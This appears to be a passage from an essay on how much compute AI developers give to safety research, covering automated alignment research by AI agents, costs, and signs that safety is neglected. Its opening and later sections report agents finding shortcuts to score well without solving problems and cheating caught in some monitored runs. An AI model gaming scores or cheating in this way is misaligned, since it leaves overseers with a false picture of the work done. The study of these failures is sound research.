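The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the math dataset, one agent noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so it could do well without using the weak model's supervision. The researchers kept the math and coding datasets out of the main search partly because the agents found so many shortcuts on them.

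Chen and colleagues tried automated research on ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each kind, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them on small open models, and used the scores to choose what to try next. Each test was limited to one H200 chip and about 30 minutes of training.

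The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehavior, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent also trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, which brought that version's scores on the ten problems close to the released model's. This second result is better evidence that automated research can help with frontier models, though only for those ten problems.

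Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck.

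The experiment shows that when research is automated, compute spending covers labor as well as testing. Five agents working for 48 hours each cost $960 for 240 hours of work, at the study's rate of about $4 an hour. Testing 150 methods for 30 minutes each takes 75 chip-hours, or $225 if we assume $3 per chip-hour. The table compares these costs with those of people working the same number of hours at $150 an hour, the rate paid to the study's human researchers. It leaves out the cost of evaluating the trained models and monitoring the agents.

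| Who does the research | Cost of 240 hours of work | Cost of training experiments | Compute as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $36,000 | $225 | 0.6% |
| AI agents | $960 | $225 | 100% |

When agents do the research, the compute bill includes nearly all of the effort except the time people spend setting up the project and checking the results, whereas it would include less than 1% of the effort if people did the work. This holds only if the company counts the agents' compute as safety research, as it would under Dean and Larsen's proposed disclosures, which divide internal inference between capability and safety work.

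Automation also weakens the argument that safety teams need little compute because they have few people. If agents can do useful safety research, a company can use compute to add research labor, so denying a safety team compute also denies it staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as already delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If its capability teams had many more agents than its safety teams, safety's share of compute would now reflect that difference in labor.

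More agents may also make chips for experiments scarcer. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed for progress in AI software:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If agents increase labor tenfold while compute for experiments stays the same, progress speeds up only about 3.5-fold. The value of an additional chip for experiments rises by the same factor, because many more ideas are waiting to be tested. If safety research works in a similar way, a team that was short of people could become short of chips. But the equation describes AI software progress in general, and the exponents for safety research could be quite different.

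So far, the automated experiments have been cheap. A company could repeat Wen and colleagues' $18,000 experiment a thousand times for $18 million, or 6% of the roughly $300 million that Anthropic may have spent on safety compute in the third quarter of 2026. Finding a thousand suitable problems would be harder than paying for the experiments. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck will shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations, since agents need a score to improve that doesn't reward shortcuts.

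Many important safety questions have no such score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could lead a company to believe a dangerous model is safe, even if the AI agents doing it are not trying to deceive anyone.

Their argument starts from a difference between safety and capability research. A capability researcher can train a model, test it, and see whether it has improved. A safety researcher can't put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge what this evidence implies about the powerful model, and they may get it wrong without noticing.

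Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to catch than people's. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistake. If two independent studies each have a 10% chance of missing a flaw, there is a 1% chance that both miss it. If both rely on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%, and more studies with the same assumption wouldn't reduce it.

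Chen and colleagues chose problems with measurable scores, so their results don't answer this objection. They also caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs they monitored. These problems were relatively easy to check, and cheating could be more common or harder to detect on others.

Compute may become a good measure of how much safety research a company attempts sooner than of how much the company learns. A company could raise its safety share by running thousands of agents on whatever research is easiest to score, yet make little progress on the questions that determine whether its next model is safe.

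### Share against amount

The third step of the argument depends on what "little effort relative to the problem" means. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 10 for safety research. Two years later it has 400 units and uses 20 for safety. Its safety share has fallen from 10% to 5%, but its safety researchers have twice as much compute.

If a safety problem takes a fixed amount of work to solve, the researchers are better off. They can now run an experiment that needs 15 units, which they couldn't do before. The same applies to building a particular test or finding out how an existing model represents a lie, so the falling share doesn't matter for these projects.

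But if every more capable model creates new safety problems, the researchers may be falling behind. Compute for everything else rose more than fourfold, from 90 units to 380. If much of that went to capability research, new problems could be arriving faster than safety researchers solve them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. An amount of safety research that is enough for today's models might therefore be too little for later ones.

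This choice reverses the result in Gan's model. Gan assumes that the speed of safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount, so the fall from 10% to 5% slows learning by 17%, however much compute the company adds. If we change only that assumption, so that learning depends on the amount of safety compute, the same change speeds learning up by 24%.

The assumption also affects when a company should do safety research. In Gan's model, it is better to use more safety compute early, and Gan gives the dependence on share as one of three reasons. In earlier economic models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, it can be better for society to move resources toward safety later, as it grows richer.

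The amount of compute and money given to safety research is the better guide to whether researchers can carry out a specific project, but the balance with capability research better indicates whether safety methods will be ready before the models that need them. Since the main worry about frontier AI is that dangerous models will arrive too soon, the balance probably matters more for judging a developer's overall plan. But safety's share of R&D compute measures that balance only roughly, because nobody has established how much safety research each advance in capability requires.

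A poor balance also doesn't mean that more safety compute is the best remedy. The developer in the example could improve the balance by cutting capability research, even if its safety researchers got no more chips. Herd and cousin_it debated a similar choice, for people who want to reduce AI risk with their own money and effort, in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026). Each persuaded the other on many points, and their positions moved much closer together.

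Even for a badly underfunded problem, extra compute would do little good if the next experiments were unlikely to teach researchers much, as Gan's more pessimistic assumptions imply. The third step therefore requires evidence about what additional research would achieve, which a safety share doesn't provide.

### Neglect by a company and neglect by the world

A problem that one company neglects may still get enough attention elsewhere. For example, a developer might do no research on one kind of safety problem because universities already study it well. Conversely, every developer might do some work on a problem that needs ten times as much. Delaney and colleagues warn that outside funders could waste money by duplicating research that companies are already doing or soon will do. To find neglected work, funders need to consider what everyone is doing, and a single company's safety share is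 little help with that.

Outside funders with enough money could probably rent a large cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the leading frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The developers' share is growing, so renting a large cluster may become harder within a few years.

Price is the more immediate problem. Renting 10,000 H100s for 30 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost $14.4 million, nearly twice OpenAI's $7.5 million grant for independent alignment research. Most universities and nonprofits could not afford that, though a large foundation or a government could.

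Money alone also can't buy access to the inside of a frontier model. Developers usually keep the weights (the trained parameters) secret, so outsiders can test how a model behaves but can't examine its internal workings or freely retrain it. A developer could solve this by giving selected researchers access, as Anthropic did for METR.

Anthropic has an interest in saying that safety research requires contact with frontier systems, since this is an argument for building them. Wen and colleagues' failed attempt to transfer a method to Sonnet 4 supports the claim, because researchers without access to such a model would not have found the problem. But most of the results in both automated research studies came from open models, and both teams released their code. An outside group could build on that work for thousands of dollars.

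Outside funding is therefore most likely to help with theory, better evaluations and experiments on open models. Delaney and colleagues also suggest that funders support different approaches from the companies, so that safety doesn't depend on only a few. Testing unreleased models, or testing methods inside a company's own training system, requires the company's cooperation, and without it a donor's money can do little.

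Donors also have to consider whether a company would fund safety research without them. If they pay for work it would have funded anyway, the company can spend its own money elsewhere, and the total amount of safety research may barely change.

### Better signs of neglect

Some observations would indicate better than a safety share whether a company is holding back useful research, but none is conclusive, as the table shows.

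| Observation | Why it could indicate neglect | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The company refuses safety teams' requests for compute more often than other teams' requests | Researchers had experiments ready and could not run them | The requests were unusually large or poorly planned |
| Safety projects wait longer than others for chips or engineers | The company puts other work first | The projects ran into technical problems |
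| The company releases a model before finishing planned safety tests | It cared more about the release date | Earlier results made the remaining tests unnecessary |
| Safety teams mostly get older chips | The company saves its best hardware for other work | The experiments run just as well on older chips |
| The company turns away qualified safety researchers | It could expand the team but chooses not to | It lacks people to manage them |
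| A safety team leaves much of its compute budget unused | The company promised compute but did not provide the staff or approvals to use it | The team had no more experiments worth running |

An unused compute budget is the hardest of these to interpret. It suggests a lack of chips was not the main problem, but the company may still have hired too few researchers. If the team also had vacancies and a long list of experiments to run, more staff would probably help. If it had enough people but few good ideas, giving it a larger share of compute would achieve little.

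A refused request for compute is also weak evidence of neglect by itself, because no developer has enough chips for everything. Gan cites Anthropic's statement to investors that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity, and that it divides a single pool among research, customers and internal use. If the company refused 40% of requests from both safety and capability teams, the refusals might just reflect this shortage. Refusing 60% of safety requests and 20% of the others would be stronger evidence of neglect.

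The value of the refused work matters as well as the refusal rate. An outside evaluator could ask each team what it would do with 10% more compute, and compare the best safety experiment that did not run with the least useful capability experiment that did. If the safety experiment could have changed a decision about releasing a model, and the capability experiment repeated an earlier result, the company was probably neglecting safety, regardless of its safety share.

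The job logs that Dean and Larsen propose would not provide this evidence, because they would not include experiments that a company refused to run. Companies would also need to record each request for compute, including its amount and purpose, the decision, and the reason for the decision.
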